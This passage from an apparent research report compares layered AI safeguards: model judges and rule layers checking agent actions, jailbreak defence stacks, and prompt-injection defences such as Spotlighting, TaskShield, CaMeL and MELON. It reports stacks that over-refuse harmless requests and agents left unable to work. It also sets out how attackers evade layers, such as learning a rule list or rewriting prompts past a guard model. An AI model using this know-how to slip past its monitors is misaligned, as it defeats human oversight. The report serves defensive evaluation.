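Choosing the second judge from another company did not clearly make the judges more independent. Pairs that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model scored 1.34 to 1.44, a little higher than the 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. But the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version or settings, so the difference may not be due to the vendor. Yang then added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections, recording the version at every call. Pairs that included DeepSeek scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as two Claude models.

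Errors also overlapped in a panel of nine judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their majority vote with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and the overlap was about as large as between Yang's judges. By the formula Kaur uses for repeated trials, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. However, the task involved no attacks, and a majority vote works differently from a stack in which any layer can block.

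Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests that changing vendor does so little to reduce shared failures because two companies' models may have learned from much of the same public text and code, and a customer may run both with the same prompts and software. Yang's judges, for instance, all used the same prompt template. It is unclear whether stronger models' failures will overlap less. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failures were less correlated among stronger models, but Goel and colleagues, whom Ghanem cites, found that models' errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

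### A better layer that added nothing

Vendors usually report how well a layer performs alone, but improving a layer does not always improve the stack. Yang found that adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the strict scoring. But of the harmful actions that a stack of three judges had let through, the added rules stopped none that the original rules had missed.

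Yang compared several possible additions by taking each of the four ways to choose three judges, counting the missed actions that the new layer caught, and adding up the four counts:

| Layer added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra catches, total over four stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
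| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

Almost all of the cloud pack's new catches were in one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. The crude pattern list, which would look worthless if tested alone, added more to the stack than the cloud pack did. This shows that lowering one layer's miss rate may not improve the profile, but fewer than twenty new catches from one rule pack are too few to show that better rules are usually redundant.

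The count of equivalent layers can be misleading here too. On the collection where the pack made most of its catches, adding the pack lowered the count for the rules and Opus from 2.05 to 1.88, although the same number of harmful actions got past both layers. The rules had become better on their own, so the same joint miss rate implied more overlap in what the two layers missed. An employer who chose the profile with the higher count would have rejected a pack that did no measured harm to security.

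### Independence without competence

A layer can fail independently of its partner and still miss many harmful actions. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of two collections, but Yang's team had tuned them on one and added rules after seeing failures on the other. The third collection covered cloud accounts, databases and software build systems, which the default rules did not target, and there the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

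This changed which stack looked better. On the largest collection, pairing the rules with a judge beat pairing two judges in all 12 strict comparisons. On the unfamiliar collection, it did so in only one of the 12. Littlewood and colleagues had warned of the same trade-off in software, where adding a very different but much less reliable program can be worse than adding a second program of the more reliable kind.

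The rules and judges also failed less independently on commands that another team had collected. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky command-line snippets from RedCode-Exec, a public benchmark. On the strict scoring, the rules missed 77% of the snippets and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The rules' misses still overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with each other, but the overlap was about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The miss rates of a rule layer and a judge multiplied on Yang's main set, but the employer can't assume they will do so on its own staff's work.

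### Shared difficulty or a shared blind spot

Two judges might miss the same action because it is hard for any judge to recognise, or because they share a specific weakness, perhaps from similar training. The employer would want to know which, because a differently trained judge might fix a shared weakness but would probably also struggle with the hard actions, which would need another kind of check.

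Yang estimated how hard each action was to catch from how many of the other layers missed it, then calculated how much of the judges' excess overlap this difficulty could explain. Difficulty explained 53.9% of the excess on the milder scoring and 61.8% on the strict one when it was estimated from the other two judges alone. Including the rules in the estimate reduced these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%. The actions and the judges' verdicts were the same in both cases, so the data do not settle what share difficulty explains.

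A better measure of difficulty might explain the unexplained part, so it is not evidence of a shared weakness. The invented judges that each missed 70% of the hard actions and 4% of the easy ones had no shared weakness, yet their miss rates were within a fraction of a percentage point of those of Haiku and Opus. Yang also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were especially likely to fool two judges at once. They seemed less likely to, though very few of them fooled both.

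Kohli got a much lower figure on the language task, where difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent voting. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an answer, and the questions that are hard for people may not be the same ones that are hard for language models.

### When a layer asks a person

Yang's layers could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for human review. Review holds an action without finally stopping it, so Yang scored every result twice, counting review as a catch on the milder scoring and as a miss on the strict one.

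This mattered mainly because of GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. No other layer sent more than 17. Yang lists five conclusions that reversed between the two scorings, though some of them weakened rather than reversed:

| What Yang compared | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate alone | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
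| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons that rules with a judge won significantly against two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra actions GPT-5.5 caught when added to three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers in pairs with GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Counting review as a catch made GPT-5.5 look more accurate, more independent and more useful to the stack than strict scoring did.

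The right choice depends on what the reviewer does, which Yang did not measure. If a layer lets through a share *a* of harmful actions and sends a share *e* to a person who refuses a share *r* of them, then

miss rate with review = *a* + *e*(1 − *r*)

The milder scoring assumes *r* is 1, and the strict scoring assumes it is 0. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like that, GPT-5.5's miss rate would be about 8.7%, much closer to the strict figure. A careful security team would refuse a larger share of dangerous commands.

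### No attacker adapted

Nobody revised an attack to get past any of these layers. Yang's figures describe how the layers overlapped on actions written in advance, so they don't establish an upper limit on what a determined attacker could do. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measures overlap on search-optimised prompts, but for jailbreak defences rather than checks on an agent's actions.

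The near-independence of rules and judges is the result most at risk from an adaptive attacker. Someone who learns the 174 patterns can word a command to match none of them, so the rule layer will miss it. The joint miss rate for such commands is the judge's miss rate, and the judge reads text that the attacker controls. Yang warns against treating a score near two as protection from an attacker looking for actions that every layer misses.

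## Do tests of single layers predict the assembled stack?

Yang's results show that a layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds, so an analyst would also need to know which attacks each layer lets through. To avoid the product rule's assumption that layers fail independently, the employer could attack each of tier two's layers separately, list the goals the attacker reached each time, and count the goals that appear on every list.

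Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the method in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* by comparing its predictions with the results of attacks on the assembled stacks. The predictions were too low, though the attacks may explain this more than the layers do.

### Three questions about two filters

Suppose the office assistant has two mail filters, A and B, and the thief wants the salary file. When only filter A is running, the thief succeeds with a fake note from the accounts department. When only filter B is running, the thief succeeds with a message in Welsh. A tester could ask three things about this pair:

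| Question | What the tester does | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Can the thief reach the same goal past each filter? | Attacks each filter separately | Yes |
| Do both filters miss the same mail? | Sends both mails to both filters | No, if each filter stops the other's mail |
| Can the thief beat the two filters together? | Attacks the assistant with both running | Yes, if the thief finds a third mail that gets past both |

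Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The formula that links φ to the joint miss rate applies to the second question, because it requires both layers to receive the same inputs. The third question matters most when an attacker can write new emails.

If both filters only block mail, any email that gets past the pair would also get past each filter alone. With unlimited attempts, separate tests could overstate the risk of an attack getting past the pair but never understate it. Real tests stop after a fixed number of attempts and miss some emails that would have worked, so they can also understate the risk.

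### Seven safeguards, attacked separately

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests on two small open chat models. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 is fairly easy to jailbreak, while Llama-2-7b-chat refuses much more often. Their main attack was a genetic search, which repeatedly recombines the most promising prompts. It tried a median of 720 prompts per request and received feedback on whether the layer had blocked each one. They ran three replicates with different random seeds, so every rate for Vicuna below comes from 300 attempts. A separate model graded the answers.

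The table gives each layer's results on Vicuna. The last column shows how many of 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, went unanswered.

| Layer | What it does | ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks prompts with too many odd tokens | 74% | 8% |
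| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early stage | 75% | 15% |
| Mid-layer probe | Reads it at a middle stage | 73% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that inclines the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | A separate model that screens the request and the answer | 3% | 26% |

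Only the guard model made a large difference. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five layers were indistinguishable from no defence. However, one of those five, the likelihood filter, stopped all 100 prompts that carried a fixed string of odd characters, though it stopped none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search.

### Comparing the layers with no defence

For each pair of layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the requests on which the attack had succeeded. The correlation (φ) ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs without the guard model. An analyst might conclude that these layers share weaknesses and that a more varied set would work better.

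The undefended control suggests otherwise. When the same attack ran twice against the bare model with different random seeds, the two lists of successes agreed at φ = 0.62. This agreement cannot come from a blind spot shared by layers, because no layers were present. It arises because the search tends to succeed on the same easy requests each time.

Five of the 15 pairs had a φ above the control value of 0.62, by at most 0.026. That excess is well within the noise, since the three comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The control value also depended on the number of replicates. No pair exceeded it after two replicates, but the third lowered it enough that these five did.

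The layers are still not independent. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly check failed together on 65% of attempts, whereas multiplying their individual failure rates predicts 53%. Differences in the difficulty of requests explain most of this kind of overlap. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the bare model, the average φ fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The share explained by difficulty was 83% when estimated with a statistical model of difficulty.

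They had expected the layers to fail together because all of them protect the same underlying model. The experiment cannot confirm this or rule it out, because that would require changing the model while keeping the layers fixed. The benchmark's pairing of harmful and harmless requests and the shared grader could also contribute to the remaining overlap. Grader inconsistency seems to account for little of the noise, since two gradings of the same answers agreed at φ = 0.93.

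The guard model let so few attacks through that there was almost nothing to correlate, so the low φ for pairs that included it (0.01 to 0.11) is weak evidence that the layers are independent. The method works best on weak layers, which an employer has the least reason to buy. It worked poorly on Llama 2, where the attack succeeded on only about 15% of attempts and the control ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

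### Giving every layer the same prompts

To answer the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the 800 final prompts from all eight searches in one replicate against every layer and the bare model.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe now had a φ of exactly 1, compared with 0.58 when the attack targeted them separately. Neither layer blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the bare model's answers, and each also had a φ of 1 with the bare model. The φ of 1 between the two layers therefore doesn't show that they have identical weaknesses, as it normally would.

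A layer can block many prompts and still be just as redundant. On Llama 2, the mid-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results agreed with the bare model's at φ = 0.965, so nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. Someone looking only at the block rate would credit the probe with stopping 64% of attacks.

### Predicted and measured success

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six assembled stacks with the genetic search. The prediction in the table is the share of attempts on which every layer in the stack had failed when attacked alone. All figures are for Vicuna.

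| Stack | Predicted ASR | Measured ASR | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Mid-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly check and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The seven-layer comparison is uninformative because too few attacks succeeded to show whether the six layers besides the guard model added anything. The attack succeeded 7 times in 300 against the full stack and 9 times against the guard model alone, and the prediction was 5.

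In the other five rows, the assembled stack did worse than predicted. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer. The six-layer stack improved on its best layer by about 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17. That improvement is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the stack (51% to 62%) and its best layer (59% to 70%) overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to layers that interact once they run together. Judging by their own control, variation between runs may explain much of it more simply. If attacks succeed 74% of the time in each of two undefended runs, and the outcomes correlate with a φ of 0.62, only about 67% of attempts will succeed in both. An analyst who treated those runs as tests of two layers would predict a 67% success rate for the stack, though the true rate with no defence is 74%. That seven-point error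 is similar to the gaps for the four pairs, which range from 7 to 9 points.

The results for the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly check strongly support this explanation. Together they blocked only seven of the 800 shared prompts, so they had very little opportunity to interact, yet the prediction for the pair was still seven points too low. A request counts towards the prediction only if every separate search succeeds on it, so a single search that fails by chance removes it.

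The problem gets worse as the number of layers grows. If a search has a 90% chance of succeeding on some request whichever layer is present, six independent searches will all succeed only 53% of the time. In the other 47% of cases, the analyst would credit the stack with protection it does not provide. Running several searches per layer, and counting a request as reachable if any succeeds, would reduce this error.

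Multiplying the six success rates would give a much worse prediction of 14%, because it counts six times the attack failures that occur even without a defence. A better method multiplies the undefended success rate of 74% by the fraction of it that remains with each layer. This gives about 64%, which is seven points too high, though one stack is not enough to judge the method.

On Llama 2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attempts. The predicted rate was 1.3%, and the best single layer let through 5.3%. Chance failures could explain much of the gap between the predicted and actual rates here too. With no defences, an attack would succeed in both of two runs on only about 6% of attempts, less than half the success rate of either run alone.

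Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a prediction built from single-layer tests is a best case. In an earlier version of their study, however, the assembled stack did better than predicted, so such predictions can evidently be wrong in either direction. Results from the separate attacks implied a 19% success rate against the six-layer stack, but the attack on the assembled stack failed on all 100 requests because the search never found a prompt that all six layers accepted. That version used a stricter token-anomaly check, which let through 35% of attacks when tested alone. The revision also set the filters' thresholds on outside data, used three replicates instead of one and corrected a fault in the random seeding, so the reversal has no single obvious cause.

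### Harmless requests that the stack refused

The evidence for interaction is much stronger on harmless requests. When the seven layers ran separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused alone, for a total of 83. No attacker was searching for prompts here, so an unlucky search can't explain the difference.

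Two of the layers change the model's input. The priming prompt adds an instruction, and the aggregator replaces the user's request with altered copies. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that these layers together produce refusals that neither causes alone, and that the probes then measure the model's activity after the layers have changed it. This is plausible, but they did not remove the layers one at a time to confirm it.

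If the layers had refused requests independently, together they would have refused 81%, close to the 83% that the assembled stack refused. The match is a coincidence, because the layers tested separately refused many of the same requests and together covered only 60%. The assembled stack also refused requests that no layer had refused alone.

The harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones, so the stack would probably refuse ordinary office requests less often. It refused 99.5% of 400 requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, compared with the 90% predicted from the separate tests. The guard model alone refused 26% of requests even in the milder set, and it allowed 3% of attacks. Adding the other six layers more than tripled the refusals without measurably improving security.

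### A second kind of attack

Based on the results so far, an employer would buy the guard model and skip the priming prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the single-layer tests with a different attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompt based on the target's reply. This attack tried 24 prompts per request, one-thirtieth as many as the genetic search.

Their published counts also show how often at least one of the two attacks succeeded:

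| Layer | Genetic search | Attacker model | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The attacker model did worse than the genetic search against every layer except the guard, where the success rate rose from 3% to 19% even though the attacker model had a much smaller budget. It seems to have rewritten the requests in a form that the guard classified as harmless, while the genetic search produced prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

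Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the attacker model's attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% failed against the bare model, so the guard seems to have added very little against this attack. The priming prompt, which had looked worthless against the genetic search, now had the lowest attack success rate of any layer.

The guard would still be a much better purchase against an attacker who could use both methods. It would have reduced that attacker's success rate from 76% to 21%, while the priming prompt would have left it unchanged. But the employer would be wrong to expect only 3% of attacks to succeed. The predictions for whole stacks have the same weakness because they come from the genetic search alone.

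### Studies with stronger layers

Five of the seven layers did almost nothing against the genetic search, so the poor results for pairs may be weak evidence about stacks of effective layers. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 jailbreak defences. They chose the best combinations at each stage, such as screening the request or screening the answer, and then joined the stages.

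These stacks reduced attack success more than their parts did alone. One pair of guards on the request cut attack success by 82.3% on average, another pair on the answer cut it by 83.7%, and the two pairs together cut it by 94.6%. Multiplying the shares that each pair let through predicts that 2.9% of the original success would remain, but the measured figure was 5.4%, nearly twice as much. This comparison is approximate because the figures are averages over five attacks. The same stack also worked on two newer models, cutting attack success by 92.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

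Luo and Han chose attacks that succeeded against undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Their figures show that effective layers can add to each other's protection, but an attacker who targeted the stack might succeed more often. They also acknowledge that layers may interact across stages, so combining the best option from each stage may not produce the best stack.

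Anthropic's jailbreak defences provide evidence from a larger and newer model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined a probe that reads Claude's internal activity with a separate classifier that reads the conversation. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe's and classifier's scores were less closely correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. A weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

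Here, tests of the parts correctly suggested that the combination would be good, but Cunningham and colleagues still had red teamers attack the assembled system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Testing of an earlier two-stage system without the probe found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. The rate was lower with the probe, but one discovery is too few to show that the probe caused the improvement.

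All three studies concern chat models that answer questions. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two old models of about seven billion parameters each, with one request per conversation and no tools. Their 300 attempts are 100 requests repeated three times, so the effective sample is smaller than 300. The size of the prediction error could be quite different for the office assistant, because an agent can try another action when one is blocked.

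## How layers interfere with one another and with the agent's work

Layers in an agent often rewrite the text that the model and the other layers go on to use. If the office assistant's cleaner deletes a sentence from the caterer's mail, the model works from the shortened mail, and the judge sees only the resulting calls. A layer can therefore do its own job correctly and still spoil another layer's work or the office manager's task. Multiplying miss rates leaves out these effects because it assumes that no layer changes what reaches the next.

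### Sixty-six configurations on the same tasks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these effects directly in *DefenseComposer*. They connected 13 published defences to one agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and assembled five stacks of four layers. They tested these stacks, every smaller stack made by removing layers from them, and the agent with no defence, 66 configurations in all. They ran each configuration on the same 40 AgentDojo tasks without an attack and on the same 240 attacked runs, which used six fixed styles of injection. Including follow-up experiments, the study covers 26,222 runs.

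Grouping their published results by the number of layers gives these averages:

| Layers | Configurations | Mean ASR | Mean benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.3% | 80% |
| 1 | 13 | 8.2% | 72% |
| 2 | 27 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 3 | 20 | 3.0% | 43% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.9% | 29% |

Successful attacks did become rarer as the stacks grew, but the agent also finished much less of its work. Between three layers and four, the average ASR fell by about one percentage point and average benign utility by about 14. (The groups contain different mixes of layers, so these are not the effects of adding a layer to any particular stack.)

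Individual stacks differed far more than the averages. Delimiters puts boundary signs around whatever a tool returns, and ToolFilter has a model choose the tools a request seems to need, then removes the rest. Together they did almost as well on attacks as a four-layer stack made up of:

- Spotlighting, which in this version inserts an eight-character marker after words in untrusted text;
- PromptArmor, which neutralises suspicious passages;
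- TaskShield, which checks each proposed tool call against the user's task;
- CommandSans, which deletes text that reads like a command.

| Configuration | ASR | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack | TDR | Tokens used, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.3% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 53.9% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 0.4% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 47.9% | 0.60 |
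| The four-layer stack | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 3.14 |
| MELON | 0.0% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 0.0% | 1.32 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.0% | 4.86 |

An employer who looked only at the ASR would choose the four-layer stack over Delimiters and ToolFilter because of a difference of one successful attack in 240, and its agent would then complete 2 of the 40 ordinary tasks instead of 31.

### When a low success rate means a broken agent

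Attacks can fail because the agent is unable to act, whether for its user or for an attacker. Chen and colleagues also tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no defences. No attack succeeded, but the model completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. In one recorded failure, it wrote a plan in prose instead of the structured tool call the software required. In *INFUSE* (2026), another prompt-injection benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of only 3.2% because its runs kept hitting a spending cap.

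A 0% attack success rate can also be real, and testers can check whether it is. Narisetty and colleagues got 0% on AgentDojo's office tasks even without a defence, and suspected a fault in their software. They found that the hidden instruction did reach the model, and that the agent could achieve three of the six attack goals when asked directly. On a representative task, the agent read the injection, ignored it and answered the user's question correctly.

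A defence layer can block attacks without greatly reducing the agent's ordinary work. *CT0* (2026) compares two guard models on AgentDojo. One cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but it also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. With the other guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

Chen and colleagues also measured the TDR, shown in the table above. This is the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeds or the agent calls a tool that can change something outside the agent, such as one for sending messages, paying bills or editing files. The TDR can include attacks that got partway, which the ASR does not count.

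Legitimate work raises the TDR too. If the office manager asks for a new price in the budget sheet, the edit counts even when the assistant ignores the white line. This is why the undefended agent's TDR was 53.9%, although only 13.3% of attacks succeeded. A TDR of zero can also mean that the agent failed to do legitimate work. Under the fixed attacks, the agent with the four-layer stack sent no message and changed no file in 240 runs, for the attacker or for the user. The few tasks it completed must have needed only reading.

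### How marking and paraphrasing break a task

Chen and colleagues traced several failures in detail, using smaller stacks on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One involved Spotlighting and a file that the agent had to add text to:

1. A tool returned the file's details, including its identifier, "3".
2. Spotlighting marked the returned text and added its eight characters to the identifier as well.
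3. The agent copied the marked identifier into its next tool call.
4. The tool looked for a file with that identifier and reported that it did not exist.

In a test without an attack, the first write succeeded when the researchers exempted file identifiers from Spotlighting's marking. CommandSans, also in this stack, normally leaves purely numeric values alone, but a marked identifier is no longer numeric. In a related test, exempting identifiers from CommandSans alone did not help because Spotlighting had already changed them.

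In another failure, a paraphrasing layer, which rewrites text to disrupt injected instructions, altered the user's own request. The user wanted the agent to find the Slack channel with the most members and post "Hi, can everybody write me their favorite hobby in DM?" The layer changed "can everybody write me" to "could everyone send me", and both the agent and TaskShield had only the rewritten request. The agent found the right channel but posted the wrong sentence, and TaskShield could not detect the error because the sentence matched the rewritten request. Giving both of them the original wording fixed the message.

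The same task revealed a different problem, in which TaskShield blocked the post because it had not received the membership lists showing which channel was largest. Giving TaskShield the lists fixed this in three repeated tests, and withholding them again brought the block back. TaskShield failed the same way when it ran alone, so not every failure inside a stack comes from a conflict between layers.

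### Why the order matters

CommandSans ignores text shorter than eight characters. One task asked the agent to copy the title "Help me", which has seven, from one file to another. When CommandSans ran first, it left the title unchanged, Spotlighting then marked it, and the agent copied it correctly. When Spotlighting ran first, its markers lengthened the title to 23 characters, so CommandSans checked it and deleted "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote only "me".

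Reordering does not always help. PromptArmor and CommandSans both clean text, and in two other tests they removed details the task needed, whichever ran first. Alotaibi and Ahmed write in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the same components in another sequence "are a different system", so a measurement of one order does not carry over to another. However, no two of the 66 configurations use the same layers in a different order, so the evidence from *DefenseComposer* on order comes from a few traces, which show that order can matter but not how often it does.

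### Extra layers that let more attacks through

A stack of layers is certain to miss no more attacks than its best layer only if the other layers do not interfere, and in Chen and colleagues' tests they sometimes did. One attack in 240 succeeded against Delimiters and ToolFilter together. Adding CommandSans raised the number to eight and lowered benign utility from 77.5% to 50.0%. CommandSans had been deleting the markers that Delimiters put around untrusted text. Restoring the markers after cleaning reduced successful attacks to zero.

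Tier three of the office assistant has the same combination, because it adds a cleaner to a stack that already relies on markers. The employer can't assume that tier three keeps all of tier two's protection unless someone has checked that the cleaner leaves the markers intact.

The largest increase came from SecInfer, a layer that makes extra model calls to check content. Adding it to Delimiters and CommandSans raised successful attacks from 5 to 24 out of 240 (10.0%), no better than CommandSans alone (8.8%). Chen and colleagues did not trace the cause. Defences trained into a model can also conflict. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) found that training a second defence into a model could bring back risks that the first had reduced, usually without much loss of general ability.

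The office assistant's address rule still applies no matter how badly the other layers garble the text. But if a marker ends up inside Dana's address, the message tool will block messages to Dana too.

### Why the four-layer stack failed

With only one of the four layers in place, benign utility was between 57.5% and 72.5%. With all four, the agent completed 5% of tasks, though it would have completed about 40% if each layer had removed the same share of tasks in the stack as it did alone.

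Three of the researchers examined the 38 failures, comparing each trace with runs of the same task under the single layers and the smaller stacks:

| Cause of the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| One layer produced the same failure alone | 6 |
| The failure appeared only when layers ran together | 18 |
| One layer changed or removed something that another layer needed | 12 |
| Unclear | 2 |

They attribute 30 of the 38 failures (79%) to interactions. The most common visible symptom was a malformed tool call. Some of the 18 may be due to chance, because a chance failure in the full stack would look like an interaction, but the gap between 40% and 5% is too large for chance to explain all of it.

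Task completion fell much less on other models. With the same stack, it dropped 30 points on Qwen-Max, from 77.5% with no defence to 47.5%, and 32.5 points on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 82.5% to 50.0%. These are still large losses, but an employer using a different model should not expect completion to fall to 5%.

Delimiters and ToolFilter probably reduce task completion more than the original result suggests. With 40 tasks, each task counts for 2.5 points, and the 95% interval around 77.5% runs from about 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues also chose this stack from 66 partly because it had done well. They later ran 40 new tasks, and their combined figures imply that the stack completed 62.5% of them, compared with 77.5% for the undefended agent. The loss was also 15 points on each of the other two models, so 15 points is a better estimate than the original 2.5.

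### Attacks written for the whole stack

All of these attack figures come from fixed texts, which almost never worked against the better stacks. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote new attacks for three complete stacks, using knowledge of the layers and their order. They made 100 attacked runs against each stack, then replayed the same attacks with no defence:

| Stack | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks with no defence |
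|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
| The four-layer stack | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

The four-layer stack did no better than the Delimiters and ToolFilter stack. The two may still differ in security, because eight successful attacks in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The three sets of attacks also differed in strength. The TaskShield and CommandSans stack had the highest ASR but stopped three-quarters of the attacks that worked on the undefended agent, while the other two stacks stopped roughly half.

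The four-layer stack's TDR was zero under the fixed attacks but 39% in this test, close to the 41% for the undefended replays. The agent was evidently able to act in many of these runs, and Chen and colleagues do not explain what had changed. It is therefore uncertain whether the 8% applies to the same nearly paralysed agent as the 5% benign utility.

They also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro search for attacks automatically, with up to five attempts per task. The search covered ten tasks for each of two stacks and eight for the third, which combines TaskShield and CommandSans. Every stack could complete all of these tasks when not under attack. The search found one successful attack against each stack, which shows that all three can be beaten but is far too little to rank them. Many of the attack texts looked like ordinary data for the task, such as changed billing details, like the false price in the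 caterer's mail.

These results give little support for assuming that a higher tier is safer just because it has more layers. The four-layer stack shares no layer with Delimiters and ToolFilter, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when layers are added to an existing tier. The results with CommandSans and SecInfer are closer to the employer's choice, and in those results the longer stacks let more attacks through.

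### CaMeL and MELON on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues tested CaMeL and MELON separately from the 66 configurations because both change how the agent runs. CaMeL plans a task before reading untrusted data. MELON runs each step a second time without the user's request. If the agent still proposes much the same tool call, the call probably came from the retrieved text, so *MELON* (2025) treats it as a sign of an attack.

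No fixed attack succeeded against CaMeL or MELON, but both designs kept the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. It completed 30.0% of them with CaMeL and 50.0% with MELON. CaMeL also took 143 seconds per task, compared with about 23 seconds for MELON and for Delimiters and ToolFilter. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that both designs can block a legitimate call when its details depend on something the agent has just read, which may explain some of the unfinished tasks. The office manager's request to copy a price from a mail into a sheet requires a call of this kind.

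CaMeL and MELON both had a TDR of zero, compared with 47.9% for Delimiters and ToolFilter. Chen and colleagues count this in their favour, since fewer state-changing calls mean fewer chances of harm. Taken at face value, it also means that neither agent sent a message or edited a file for its user in any attacked run. Adding Spotlighting to MELON raised its TDR to 34.2% and its benign utility to 55.0%, while adding ToolFilter halved its benign utility to 25.0%.

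Other measurements suggest that the loss of utility from CaMeL depends heavily on the model. Ma and colleagues found a benign utility of 28.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, close to Chen and colleagues' figure, but 52.6% on GPT-5.4-mini. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested systems of several cooperating agents on industrial tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because CaMeL writes its program before it receives any tool output.

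ToolFilter's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Used alone, it reduced benign utility on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 80.0% to 52.5%, but AgentDojo's published runs on GPT-4o show no loss, according to *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026). Its effect on token use also varies. Chen and colleagues found that it roughly halved token use, whereas *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that runs with a tool filter used, on average, about four times as many tokens as runs with no defence.

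AgentDojo's choice of tasks also helps ToolFilter, which picks the tools before the agent has read anything. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Every task in their own benchmark does, and there a tool filter cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 53.3% to 8.3%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL on that benchmark, but it completed no tasks with any of four models. An employer whose staff often ask the assistant to follow the instructions in an email can expect results closer to these than to AgentDojo's.

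### Can engineers repair the interference?

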